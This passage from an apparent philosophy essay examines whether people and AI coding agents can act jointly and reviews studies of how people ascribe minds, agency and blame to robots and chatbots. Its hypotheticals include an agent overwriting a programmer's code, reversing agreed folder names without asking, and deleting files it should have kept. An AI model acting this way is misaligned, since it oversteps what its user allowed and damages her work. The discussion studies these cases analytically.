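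A weakness of this test is that what is practical depends on us as well as on the system. If researchers learned to read a model's internal workings easily, an explanation without beliefs and goals might become practical even though the system had not changed. List can answer that mechanistic explanations, even when we have them, often miss what makes the difference to an action. On his account, a mental state causes an action in the relevant sense if the action would not have happened without that state, and would still have happened with it in other similar circumstances. When he raises his arm to vote, his intention meets both conditions, but the exact state of his brain does not, because a slightly different state would also have raised the arm.

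The programmer can apply the same test to the coding agent. If the agent makes the same repair however the error message is worded, and leaves the function alone when she asks only for a summary of the code, then the goal of making the tests pass affects the edit. Barandiaran and colleagues could still say that the goal belongs to her and not to the agent, but that would not change the result.

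## Whether a person and a machine with minimal agency can act jointly

Belief and desire may explain each of the agent's edits without explaining what the agent and the programmer are doing together. Two strangers who happen to walk along the same pavement at the same speed have reasons for every step, and an observer might predict both of them perfectly, but they aren't taking a walk together. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, use an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show that people who walk together, unlike these strangers, believe they have obligations to each other. Each keeps to a pace the other can manage, waits while the other ties a shoe, and may complain if the other veers off into the woods without a word.

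Suppose the programmer and the agent now divide the job. The agent writes the part that sorts receipts into monthly folders, and she writes the part that adds up the receipts in each folder and enters the totals in a spreadsheet. Are they writing a program together, or is she writing one using an unusual tool?

### Bratman's conditions for shared activity

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared activity out of the intentions of individuals. On his account, two people share an intention to do something if they meet three conditions:

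- Each intends that they do it together.
- Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
- All this is common knowledge between them, so that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

The second condition excludes what Bratman calls the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together. A gangster who throws a rival into the boot of his car and drives to San Francisco intends that they both get there, and they do, but the rival's intentions play no part in getting them there.

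Plans mesh if people can carry them all out together. If the agent plans to call a folder "April" and the programmer's code looks for one called "04", each plan is fine by itself, but together they produce an empty spreadsheet. Partners' plans need not mesh from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, Bratman requires only that each partner intends them to mesh. A partner who intends this will normally also help the other and rule out options that would get in the way.

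Strasser and Wilby follow Bratman in holding that joint action requires both partners to intend the end, as well as to have plans that fit together. They imagine two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them only because a chef is holding a gun on him. Even if one poured the butter exactly as the other whisked, they would not be truly collaborating. Strasser and Wilby see a similar problem with AI partners, since they doubt that any existing system can intend an end. On their reading, the coding agent can have plans that fit its partner's, but it does not intend the end.

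The example doesn't quite support this. The frightened cook does intend to make the sauce, because he expects to be shot if he doesn't. The threat spoils the collaboration, and nobody is threatening the agent. Bratman's first condition also doesn't require partners to want the activity for its own sake. A decorator who works only for the wages can still intend that he and a colleague paint the house. If adopting a goal someone else set counts as intending it, the agent may meet this condition.

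It is less clear that the agent intends that *they* write the program. Suppose it could finish sooner by replacing the programmer's half with its own code. An agent that aims only at a working program has no reason not to do this, and the two would then have written the program together only in the mafia sense. If it points out a mistake in her half and leaves her to correct it, we have some reason to ascribe to it an aim that includes her. The evidence is weaker if she has told it not to edit her files, because it may just be following that instruction.

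Common knowledge is easier to establish. The person and the agent can both consult the record of the session, and each can tell that the other has access to it. But the agent may lose part of that record when the software shortens a long session, and the person may not notice.

Failing these conditions would not rule out joint action, since Bratman offers them as jointly sufficient for a shared intention, not as necessary. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) also limits its discussion to modest sociality, meaning small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else. Two people singing a duet qualify, but an orchestra with a conductor does not, and neither does a school trip led by a teacher. The programmer can give the agent orders and end the session, so their work resembles the school trip and would fall outside modest sociality even if the agent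 had the mind of an adult. They could still be acting jointly, though, since the teacher and the children do visit the museum together, and not in the mafia sense.

### Strasser's weaker conditions

Strasser tries to describe joint action that demands less of one partner than of the other. Strasser's *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?* (2015) argues that a goal and certain social and cognitive abilities may be enough to take part in a collective action, even without a theory of other people's minds or emotions. *From tools to social agents* (2020), also by Strasser, develops this into minimal conditions for an artificial partner.

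Strasser's main step is to drop the assumption that partners in a joint action must have the same abilities. A parent and a small child can bake a cake together even if only the parent can follow the recipe. Similarly, a person and a machine may meet different conditions for taking part, or meet the same condition in different ways. Strasser calls this an asymmetric joint action.

Besides minimal agency, the machine must be able to coordinate with its partner, which requires anticipating what the partner will do and what will result. Strasser borrows Butterfill and Apperly's idea that a creature can do this by tracking where others last encountered an object. If the agent renames a folder while the programmer is at lunch, it can expect her to look for the folder under the old name, even if it has no concept of belief.

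Partners must also exchange social information, which roughly means letting each other know what they are doing, what they want and what they expect. People do much of this with glances and tone of voice. The programmer and the agent have to do it in writing, for example when she mentions that she is unsure about the spreadsheet's layout, or when the agent reports that it has renamed a folder. Strasser requires a social agent to contribute to such an exchange and to influence the outcome of the interaction.

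Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, says that a minimal sense of commitment helps make coordination possible. A commitment in the strict sense is an obligation that arises when one person gives another an assurance and the other acknowledges it. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, wanted to explain how people can feel committed even when nobody has promised anything.

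Michael and Salice illustrate this with two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who smoke a cigarette together every afternoon until one day Polly doesn't turn up. They never agreed to meet, but Polly may feel that she owes Pam an explanation. This feeling will be stronger after two years of shared breaks than after two weeks, and stronger if Pam has stopped bringing her own lighter or has to climb five flights of stairs to meet her.

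Pam has a goal that she can't reach without Polly. To the extent that Pam expects Polly to come because of this, she has a sense that Polly is committed. To the extent that Pam's expectation motivates Polly to come, Polly has a sense of being committed. Either sense of commitment can occur without the other. Strasser counts one as enough, and in the most minimal case only the human partner has any sense of commitment.

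The divided programming task then looks like this:

| Condition | The programmer | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Chose the job and can give it up | Chooses its own steps towards the goal she set |
| Anticipation | Expects the agent to read her code before it names the folders | Works out from her code which folder names it will look for |
| Sense of commitment | Counts on having the folders by evening because she needs them for her half | Need not have one |
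| Exchange of social information | Tells the agent what she is working on and what she hasn't decided | Reports its changes and asks about what it can't settle alone |

The agent meets these conditions fairly easily, but the one about commitment excludes very little. Michael and Salice describe a man called Frank who relies on his phone for the address of a party. When the battery runs out, he gets angry with the phone as though it had betrayed him. Frank has the human side of a sense of commitment even though the phone contributes nothing to it, so the condition can't distinguish partners from tools. If the coding agent is more of a partner than Frank's phone, it is because the agent anticipates what the programmer will do and tells her what she needs to know.

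### Could the machine be committed too?

Michael and Salice distinguish four forms that commitment could take between people and robots. A person may feel committed to a robot, or may feel that the robot is committed to her. A robot may act partly because it registers that a person expects it to, or may expect a contribution from the person.

Michael and Salice also consider the objection that robots can't commit. Someone who is committed resists tempting alternatives, but it seems a robot couldn't resist the option that its programmers made it value most. And if they made it value keeping its word, it would seem to keep its word because of the programming rather than a commitment. Michael and Salice set this objection aside because they want to find out how to design robots that people interact with as though there were commitments, whether or not there are any.

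The second part of the objection would also count against human promises. A woman whose parents brought her up to keep her promises does so partly because of her upbringing, but her promises are still real. The first part does point to a real difference. Commitments are useful because they make people predictable even when their wishes change. If an AI partner's ends stay fixed, as Strasser and Wilby assume, it doesn't need commitments for that purpose. The coding agent is more likely to break an agreement by losing track of it than by changing its ends.

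One could still look for evidence of commitment on the machine's side. The programmer might mention that she will need the folders tonight. If the agent then finishes them before tidying its code, and would otherwise have tidied first, her expectation has affected what it does. But the agent may have taken her remark as an instruction. It would be stronger evidence if the agent warned her, without being asked, that it was going to be late.

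### Quasi-sociality and the junior participant

*Quasi-Sociality* (Strasser and Schwitzgebel 2023) places some interactions with AI systems between tool use and proper social interaction. In a quasi-social interaction, a person uses her social skills and treats the machine somewhat as she would treat another person, and doing so is not entirely fictional or pointless. For instance, if she asks the agent why it chose a folder name, it may, unlike a hammer, give an answer that helps her decide whether to keep the name. Strasser and Schwitzgebel discuss arguments for and against ascribing quasi-social agency to language models, and raise the possibility that future models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions.

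The word "junior" only partly suits the coding agent. A child who helps bake a cake usually knows less about baking than the parent, whereas the agent may write better code than the programmer. But the programmer decides what the program is for, can call off the work, and will have to explain any wrong totals to the tax office.

Strasser arranges interactions on a scale from tool use, through interactions with machines, animals and infants, to interactions between adults. She prefers a scale to a third category between tools and partners because three categories would leave two gaps to fill instead of one. This argument also counts against the AI-stance, which is an extra category too. If sociality comes in degrees, we might expect explanations to change by degrees as well, as with Dennett's thermostat.

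A single scale places dogs above machines, which is a problem because a dog can't discuss folder names. AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, avoids this by giving social agency several dimensions, each of which comes in degrees. A language model without a body or feelings can then score well on one dimension and badly on the others. AbuMusab argues that the capacity to converse is enough to make a chatbot a social agent, even if it has no beliefs or intentions about what it writes. The chatbot must reply coherently and relevantly for a reasonable length of time, cope with unexpected remarks, and succeed in perhaps 70 per cent of cases.

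The coding agent easily meets this standard, but a partner in conversation is not necessarily a partner in other activities. For example, a chatbot could discuss the receipts with the programmer while she sorted them by herself.

### Joint action without partnership

In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) count some work with machines as joint action, but they require much more for social partnership. They classify interactions mainly by whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people anticipated everything the machine might do.

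| Kind of interaction | Is there a shared goal? | Did people anticipate the machine's options? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No, but each takes account of the other | Fully or partly |
| Collaboration | Yes, and the person defines it | Fully |
| Cooperation | Yes, and the person defines it | Not fully |
| Social partnership | Not the deciding question | Not the deciding question |

A virus scanner that pauses when the user needs the computer's memory only coordinates with her, but the coding agent cooperates, since nobody programmed its question about American receipts in advance. To show how much cooperation can achieve, Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. It keeps taking a winding route through a mountain's shadow, and when the scientists try to steer it into the sun, it warns them against it. Months later they discover that an unknown energy field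 would have drained it on the sunny route. The rover helped them understand something none of them had foreseen, though Schmidt and Loidolt call its contribution "blind" because only the scientists grasped what it meant.

In Schmidt and Loidolt's view, social partners must be able to treat each other as ends in themselves and not only as means. They think this requires consciousness, so for them a human's feeling that she has a partner is not enough. They therefore recommend judging a machine by its reliability, which we can measure, and keeping the word "trust" for partners with intentions of their own. On this advice, the programmer should ask how often the agent's folders have been right, not whether it would let her down.

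Schmidt and Loidolt's argument for consciousness has a weak step. Some philosophers think that people who act together intend in a special "we" mode, and Schmidt and Loidolt ask how anyone could tell this mode from ordinary intending except by what it is like to be in it. But the difference might also appear in behaviour, for instance if one partner stays to help after finishing her own share. They also contradict themselves about commitment, claiming first that collaboration with machines involves no joint commitments and later that it requires them.

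The philosopher Johanna Seibt starts from the stricter premise that robots can't work in the full sense of the word. She concludes that people can't work together with them and that we need new terms for what they do instead. Her classification covers interactions in which one side lacks the capacities needed for human action under norms and only simulates them. She distinguishes five ways of simulating a capacity. An action has several parts, and a robot may simulate different parts in different ways, so she gives each action a table of the possible combinations.

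Handing over finished work includes saving the files, telling one's partner that they are ready, and vouching for them. The programmer might conclude that the agent simulates the vouching much less fully than the telling. This is more informative than judging only whether the agent is a partner, because it identifies what is missing. Seibt also describes each interaction from at least three points of view. What looks like teamwork to an onlooker may feel to the person involved like working alongside a robot, or merely next to it.

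The idea of simulation fits some parts of an action better than others. An agent that lacks any sense of responsibility may simulate vouching for its work, but it actually sorts the receipts, since they end up in the right folders. Much of what the programmer relies on is tasks that the agent actually performs.

### Agents without feelings, and agency without agents

In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents* (2025), Franda and Sansò object to applying the notion of quasi-sociality to AI systems. They accept that it suits young children and animals, which lack an adult's cognitive abilities but have emotions through which they can genuinely connect with others. AI systems lack both the abilities and the emotions, so Franda and Sansò explore the view that these systems are agents, because they act with a purpose, but not social agents.

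Dividing a programming task doesn't obviously require emotions. Two strangers can carry a wardrobe downstairs together without feeling much for each other. Emotions matter more when cooperation becomes difficult. Michael and Salice note that people keep commitments partly because they would feel guilty if they didn't, and that others rely on them for this reason. An agent without feelings can't give the programmer this reason to rely on it. But if it kept to their agreements for some other reason, Franda and Sansò would need to explain why the result was not joint action, or accept that joint action doesn't always require social agents.

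Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), think it is a mistake to look, as all these philosophers do, for something that the machine has or lacks. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people give to one another, and to things, when dealing with them, so whether something counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the situation. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who denies that agency is a quantity that one can have more or less of. If she is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine has minimal agency. Timaite and Castelle also warn that calling models "agentic" can help companies shift the blame for what their products do.

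Kropp and Renner take a related approach to automated healthcare, describing a "co-agency" that arises from interactions among medical staff, patients, digital instruments and machine learning systems. A hospital that wanted to know why a patient received a certain treatment would then have to examine the whole network, not just the software.

This fits Strasser's test for partnership, which depends on how a person and a machine share control. But the status that people confer on a machine isn't enough for joint action. If an agent never reads a programmer's code, their folder names will clash even if she calls it a colleague.

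### What belief and desire leave out

We can explain the agent's part in the work from the intentional stance by saying that it renamed its folders because it wanted the totals to come out right and believed that the programmer's code looked for numbers. We can also ascribe to it attitudes about the programmer, such as the belief that she won't notice the change unless it tells her.

Whether the intentional stance leaves anything out depends partly on which account of joint action is correct. Bratman aims to reduce a shared intention to individual intentions and the relations between them. If he is right, someone who takes the intentional stance towards both the programmer and the agent can in principle describe everything that makes their activity shared. Gilbert thinks that people who act together are jointly committed and form a "plural subject". On her view, a complete list of what each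 of them believes and wants would still omit the joint commitment.

Suppose the programmer and the agent have agreed to name folders with numbers, and overnight the agent changes them back to the names of months because new software handles those better. The agent's beliefs and desires explain the change, but not why the programmer might be entitled to complain that it should have asked her first. If a human colleague had made the change, she could appeal to their agreement. With the agent, the commitment may exist only on her side, as Strasser's most minimal case allows. She can then correct what the agent did, but she probably has no complaint against it.

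Mutual recognition is also missing. A hunter and a poacher can each predict what the other will do from his beliefs and desires without regarding him as a partner. Partners also give weight to each other's views. The programmer recognises the agent as a partner if she changes her folder names because it has objected and she thinks its objection deserves an answer. If she changes them only because she predicts that its code will otherwise fail, she treats it as one more fact about the project. The agent might treat her in either way too, and we can't tell which just because it renamed its folders to suit her.

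## How people in fact interpret robots and chatbots

Strasser and Wilby worry that people who explain a machine by belief and desire will slide into treating it as a moral agent. This is a claim about human psychology, so experiments can test it, but they have to separate three questions: whether people take the intentional stance towards machines, whether it helps them predict what the machine will do, and whether it leads them to assume things they have no grounds for, such as that the machine has feelings or deserves blame. A programmer who says that her agent "wants" the tests to pass may mean a lot or very little by it. She could talk freely about what the agent believes, predict its edits badly, and never think of blaming it.

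Evidence about how people interpret robots and chatbots could not show that the intentional stance is justified. Even if every thermostat owner believed that their thermostat was angry with them, that would only show what the owners believe.

### Cheating at cards or losing its balance

The most widely discussed measure of the intentional stance is a questionnaire by Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It has 34 picture stories, each of three photographs, about a humanoid robot called iCub. Under each story are a mental and a mechanical description of what iCub was doing, with a slider between them. A score of 0 means that someone fully preferred the mechanical description, and 100 that they fully preferred the mental one. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, picks out a story in which iCub plays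 cards with a man and leans towards the man's hand while he is looking away. The mental description is that iCub was trying to cheat, and the mechanical one is that it was unbalanced for a moment.

The 106 Italian-speaking participants scored 40.7 on average, slightly on the mechanical side. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 scored below 50 overall and 27 scored above it. Their individual answers were mostly near one end of the slider or the other, so the average was middling because people chose one description for some stories and the other for the rest.

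Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot. Their statistics support only "sometimes", because they compared the average score with 0, which people would get only by choosing the mechanical description every time. They also had no human comparison, because when they tried one, people found mechanical descriptions of a human being very strange. Nobody therefore knows what a person would have scored in place of iCub, the robot in the study.

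In the averages Marchesi and colleagues published for each story, the 13 stories with a person in them score about 50 on average and the 21 without one about 35, a difference that bears on hybrid interactions. Eight of the nine stories that scored above 50 had a person in them. However, when the researchers looked for a common factor behind people's answers, they found no sign that it was the presence of a person. The stories also differed in other ways, so the person's presence may not be the cause of the higher scores. Still, it would make sense if people found it easier to see a purpose in a robot's actions when it is acting with someone.

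Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) improved the instrument in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* but kept its basic form, asking people to judge mental and mechanical descriptions of photographs. In two studies, they found that the answers had a reliable structure. This shows that the test measures something consistently, but not that it measures the intentional stance. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a methods paper, points out that in surveys like this one, people who judge a robot from pictures or written stories give a considered opinion, which may differ from how they would react to the robot itself.

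The wording of the descriptions is also a problem. In another story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The mechanical description says that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri objects that a thing can track a movement only if something inside it represents the movement, so people who choose this description may still be ascribing a mental state. They may also choose it because they fear the experimenter will laugh at them.

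### Mental words without rationality

Datteri's main objection is that the questionnaires test whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them, as Dennett's stance requires. This objection would remain even if the wording were perfect.

When the battery light on a robot vacuum cleaner comes on, its owner might think that the robot believes its battery is low and the charging dock is in the kitchen, and that it wants to recharge. To predict what the robot will do, she must also assume something about how such states lead to behaviour. She might assume, as Dennett does, that the robot will do whatever is most rational. Or she might assume a rule that whenever the robot wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Both assumptions predict that it will head for the kitchen, but the second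 does not refer to rationality. Datteri shows that such predictions need not assume rationality by imagining an owner who ascribes a fallacious rule to the robot. Under this rule, the robot concludes that it is Friday from "if it is Friday, it is laundry day" and "it is laundry day". The owner could use this rule to predict what the robot will believe just as easily as she could use a valid one.

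Datteri suggests an owner who thinks like this has taken "a kind of mentalistic design stance", which Dennett doesn't explicitly discuss. Datteri thinks ordinary people may well take this stance, because they know robots are built to work in regular ways. Someone who says iCub was trying to cheat might equally expect it to cheat stupidly, by leaning over while its opponent is watching.

People can also expect a system to behave rationally without ascribing a mind to it. The psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis" is a method of predicting what a system will do by working out how it could best reach its goal, given its surroundings and limited computing power. On this approach, we can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range without supposing that it wants to.

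The difference matters when people have to act on a prediction. A pedestrian may be sure that a driverless car "wants" to avoid hurting her but still stay on the kerb because she doubts that it will act sensibly on that desire.

Datteri's model for a better experiment is a 1995 study of twelve-month-old infants by Gergely and colleagues. One group of infants repeatedly saw a ball curve around an obstacle to reach its destination. Another group saw the same curve, but the obstacle stood behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. Gergely and colleagues then removed the obstacle and showed both groups a ball that went straight to its destination and one that took the curve. Infants who had seen the ball avoid an obstacle were more surprised by the curve than by the straight path, even though only the curve was familiar to them. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available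 path. If they had merely learned that it moved in a curve, the straight path should have surprised them more.

To adapt this to the vacuum cleaner, researchers could let people watch it drive down the hall to its dock several times and then put a chair across the hall. People who think the robot is rational should expect it to detour through the living room, while people who have only learned a rule about turning towards the kitchen should expect it to run into the chair. The researchers would also have to determine what else people think the robot believes. Otherwise, as Datteri notes, one can make almost any odd movement look rational by supposing, for instance, that the robot believes there is a better dock in the dining room.

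Even that would not establish the full intentional stance, because people might expect the robot to take the best route without ascribing any beliefs to it. The infants' surprise is weak evidence for the same reason, because a goal and a preference for short paths are enough to explain it. A stronger test would move the dock from the kitchen to the study while the robot was switched off. People who predict the robot's behavior from its beliefs should expect it to go to the kitchen first, while people who only expect it to reach the dock efficiently should expect it to go to the study.

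Whether the stance helps people is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by comparing people's predictions with what the machine then does, and few have tried. In 2020, Thellman and Ziemke complained that no research had yet examined how well people predict robots from what they assume the robots can perceive. Datteri quotes this complaint and counts their own study among the few that address the issue. Laypeople who know neither the physics of a robot nor its program can also predict it without the stance, by learning its habits. An owner who has seen a robot vacuum cleaner go to the kitchen fifty times can predict that it will go there again without any view about what it wants.

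### Sharing a task with Bobby

In these questionnaires, people only look at the robots they judge. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, instead gave participants a partner and studied their "sense of agency", the feeling of causing what happens. On each trial, participants pressed a key to stop a circle growing on the screen. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if they waited too long, the circle turned red and they lost the most. In some blocks of trials they worked alone. In others, "Bobby", an artificial partner with a smiling face, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to respond on 30 per cent of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80 per cent of its full size.

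The experiment measured participants' sense of agency in two ways. They rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 to 100. They also estimated the time between a tone, which sounded when the circle stopped, and a change in the circle's colour, by holding down a key for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. People tend to experience the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, and many psychologists treat this shortening, called temporal binding, as an implicit sign of agency. A second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

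| Condition | Control rating, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Estimated gap ÷ real gap, first experiment | Estimated gap ÷ real gap, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watched | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby could act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

After exclusions, Le and colleagues analysed data from 123 people in their first experiment and 102 in their second. Participants felt less in control when their partner, Bobby, could also act, even though the analysis included only trials on which the participants had pressed the key themselves. Yet they also judged the gap between their keypress and its outcome to be shorter, which suggests a stronger implicit sense of agency. Le and colleagues propose that people share out responsibility when they reflect on what happened, while a more automatic process distinguishes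 their own actions more sharply from their partner's.

The evidence for the drop in felt control is much stronger than the evidence for the change in timing. Over both experiments, the data were more than 1,000 times as likely if the drop was real as if there was none. For the change in timing, they were only about three times as likely. In the second experiment, the timing when Bobby only watched did not differ reliably from the timing in either of the other conditions, so it is uncertain whether Bobby's power to act caused the change. The experiment measured only how long people held down a key, although Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, writes of "unconscious brain activity".

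Earlier findings on timing are also mixed. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes a study by Obhi and Hall in which people pressed keys alongside a hidden partner. The review reports that the gap between key press and tone seemed shorter when the partner was human but not when it was a computer, even on trials where people knew they had caused the tone themselves. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues found in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* that merely watching a toy robot act could produce the effect, provided people saw the robot as a social actor and not as an object. Some researchers doubt that the measure has much to do with intention, because similar shortening occurs between causes and effects that nobody intended.

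It is unclear whether people have to ascribe a mind to Bobby to feel less in control beside it. Le and colleagues cite a study by Ciardo and colleagues in which a robot that could stop a balloon from bursting lowered people's sense of control, but a mechanical pump did not, which suggests that the partner has to seem to act intentionally. But participants' general tendency to see human traits in machines and animals had no detectable relation to either of Le and colleagues' measures. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, reports that control ratings fell whether people thought their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. This may be because the outcome depends less on you when something else might stop the circle first, whether or not you think it has a mind.

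The study therefore does not show that people credited Bobby with moral agency, because Le and colleagues asked how much control participants felt, not whether Bobby was to blame for lost points. They also told Dolan that Bobby was supposed to feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle, so if participants did credit it with feelings, the instructions had suggested it. The practical worry for the programmer is that she may check less carefully if she feels less responsible for the receipts because the agent could also catch a mistake, even if she regards it as a mere program.

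### Do people only pretend?

People greet and thank social robots even though they know the robots are machines. To explain this, Clark and Fischer (2023) propose in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people treat a robot as a depiction of an agent, much as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

On this account, a depiction involves three scenes. For Michelangelo's *David*, these are a block of marble, the marble seen as a statue of a man, and the young warrior whom the viewer imagines about to fight Goliath. For Honda's robot Asimo, they are a machine of metal and plastic, the machine seen as a figure with arms and legs, and a character called Asimo who likes kicking footballs. A statue leads us to imagine another time and place, but we imagine a robot's character as present in our own, so we can interact with it, for example by kicking the ball back.

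This explains how quickly people change their attitude. In an example from Clark and Fischer, a robot called Smooth offered water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" One of them raised her glass and answered. A moment later she was talking about the robot to her friends in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a human waiter. It also explains why some people never join in. In one study, about half the people who typed questions to a robot receptionist greeted it first, and the others used it like an information kiosk. People should differ less than this if, as an older theory holds, they can't help responding to machines socially.

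Clark and Fischer cite a study by Kahn and colleagues in which 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings, but 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer think the participants were attributing feelings to Robovie the character, but were talking about the machine when they said it could be sold.

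A simpler reading is that the children may have seen Robovie as a lesser kind of being, like a dog, which has feelings but can still be sold. In one of the many published replies, Friedman and Tasimi similarly suggest that people may see robots as genuine agents "with limited moral worth and limited mental capacities". Other critics, Eng, Chi and Gray, argue that people treat robots as real social agents, especially when interacting with them.

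Clark and Fischer answered their critics in *On depicting social agents* (2023). They reply to Eng and colleagues that if people see a robot *as* a real agent, it isn't one. This misses the point, because the dispute is over what people think the robot is. A visitor who mistakes a waxwork for a museum guard is looking at a depiction without knowing it. Clark and Fischer respond more convincingly to the objection that people have real emotions and get real things done with robots. Audiences cry real tears at films, and a depicted character can hand over a real glass of water.

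In one questionnaire study, people rated gadgets, including a pillow that could give a hug, on how far each had "a mind of its own" or "free will". Clark and Fischer think these people were using metaphors and would have said no if asked whether the pillow literally had free will. If so, high scores on such scales are weak evidence of what people believe. But Dennett's intentional stance does not require people to take such words literally.

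Clark and Fischer see merit in the intentional stance. They apply it to the character a robot depicts, and the design stance to the machine's physical design. But they think the intentional stance overlooks that people try to ascribe the states the character's creators intended, as viewers of Michelangelo's David try to see the David he had in mind. This account fits a robot waiter better than a coding agent. Nobody wrote a belief about date formats into the agent for the programmer to recognise, and when she asks what it takes 03/04 to mean, she wants to know what it will do to her files. A chatbot's cheerful manner is easier to see as part of a character its makers designed.

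People who are pretending should act differently from people who believe when something real is at stake. A theatre audience doesn't call an ambulance when Polonius is stabbed. Similarly, someone who only plays along with a medical chatbot's concern would probably check how reliable the software is before acting on its advice, while someone who believes the concern is real may trust the advice for that reason. Greetings and toasts carry no risk, so researchers can't use them to distinguish pretence from belief.

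### Feelings and blame

Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human-like properties to things that aren't human. It is broader than the intentional stance because it also covers feelings and personality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and stresses a distinction between agency, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, and experience, which covers states such as pain and pleasure. People can ascribe one without the other. Clark and Fischer describe a study by Gray and colleagues in which people rated a robot as moderate in agency and low in experience.

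Culture also seems to affect whether people ascribe thought to robots separately from whether they ascribe emotion. Freire and colleagues report a study of people's beliefs that objects and natural things have a spirit. Among East Asian participants, these beliefs made people more willing to ascribe thought to robots but had no effect on whether they ascribed emotion. Among Western participants, the beliefs made people more willing to ascribe emotion but had no effect on whether they ascribed thought. If explaining a machine by its thoughts automatically led people to ascribe feelings to it, the two should increase and decrease together.

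These findings count against a strong version of Strasser and Wilby's worry, that people make the demanding assumptions whenever they take the intentional stance. The weaker claim that people often make these assumptions has more support. Most of the children credited Robovie with feelings after only fifteen minutes. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote online that it got angry or sad, and one called it part of the family. However, 75 per cent of the owners' posts also contained words like "battery" or "computer".

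Clark and Fischer cite evidence that people hold a robot more responsible the more human features it has. But they think people also hold whoever is in charge of the robot responsible. They compare this to a customer who is insulted by a bakery assistant and blames the assistant, but holds the bakery legally responsible. Similarly, a pupil may blame a robot tutor for a mistake and still hold the school or the manufacturer responsible. So people can blame a machine without excusing any human, the outcome that those who worry about responsibility gaps fear most.

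Most of this evidence concerns robots, and people may be even more inclined to attribute minds to chatbots. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that there is a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. They suggest that people may respond to a chatbot as if it had a human-like mind even when they know it is a computer. Grammar may contribute too, since a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already treats the program as a speaker. iCub was shown as a silent robot in three photographs, so its score of 40.7 is a poor guide to how people see a partner that explains its edits and apologises for its mistakes.

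Researchers could test Strasser and Wilby's worry directly by having people work with the same AI agent after different introductions. Some would learn to explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires, others by how its makers designed it, and others by the AI-stance. Everyone would predict the agent's next steps, and the agent would then delete some files it should have kept. If the first group blamed the agent more than the others did, or blamed its makers and themselves less, the intentional stance would bring with it the moral assumptions that Strasser and Wilby fear. If blame depended instead on whether the agent had a name and apologised, changing how people explain its behaviour would do little good, and designers would do better to change how it talks.
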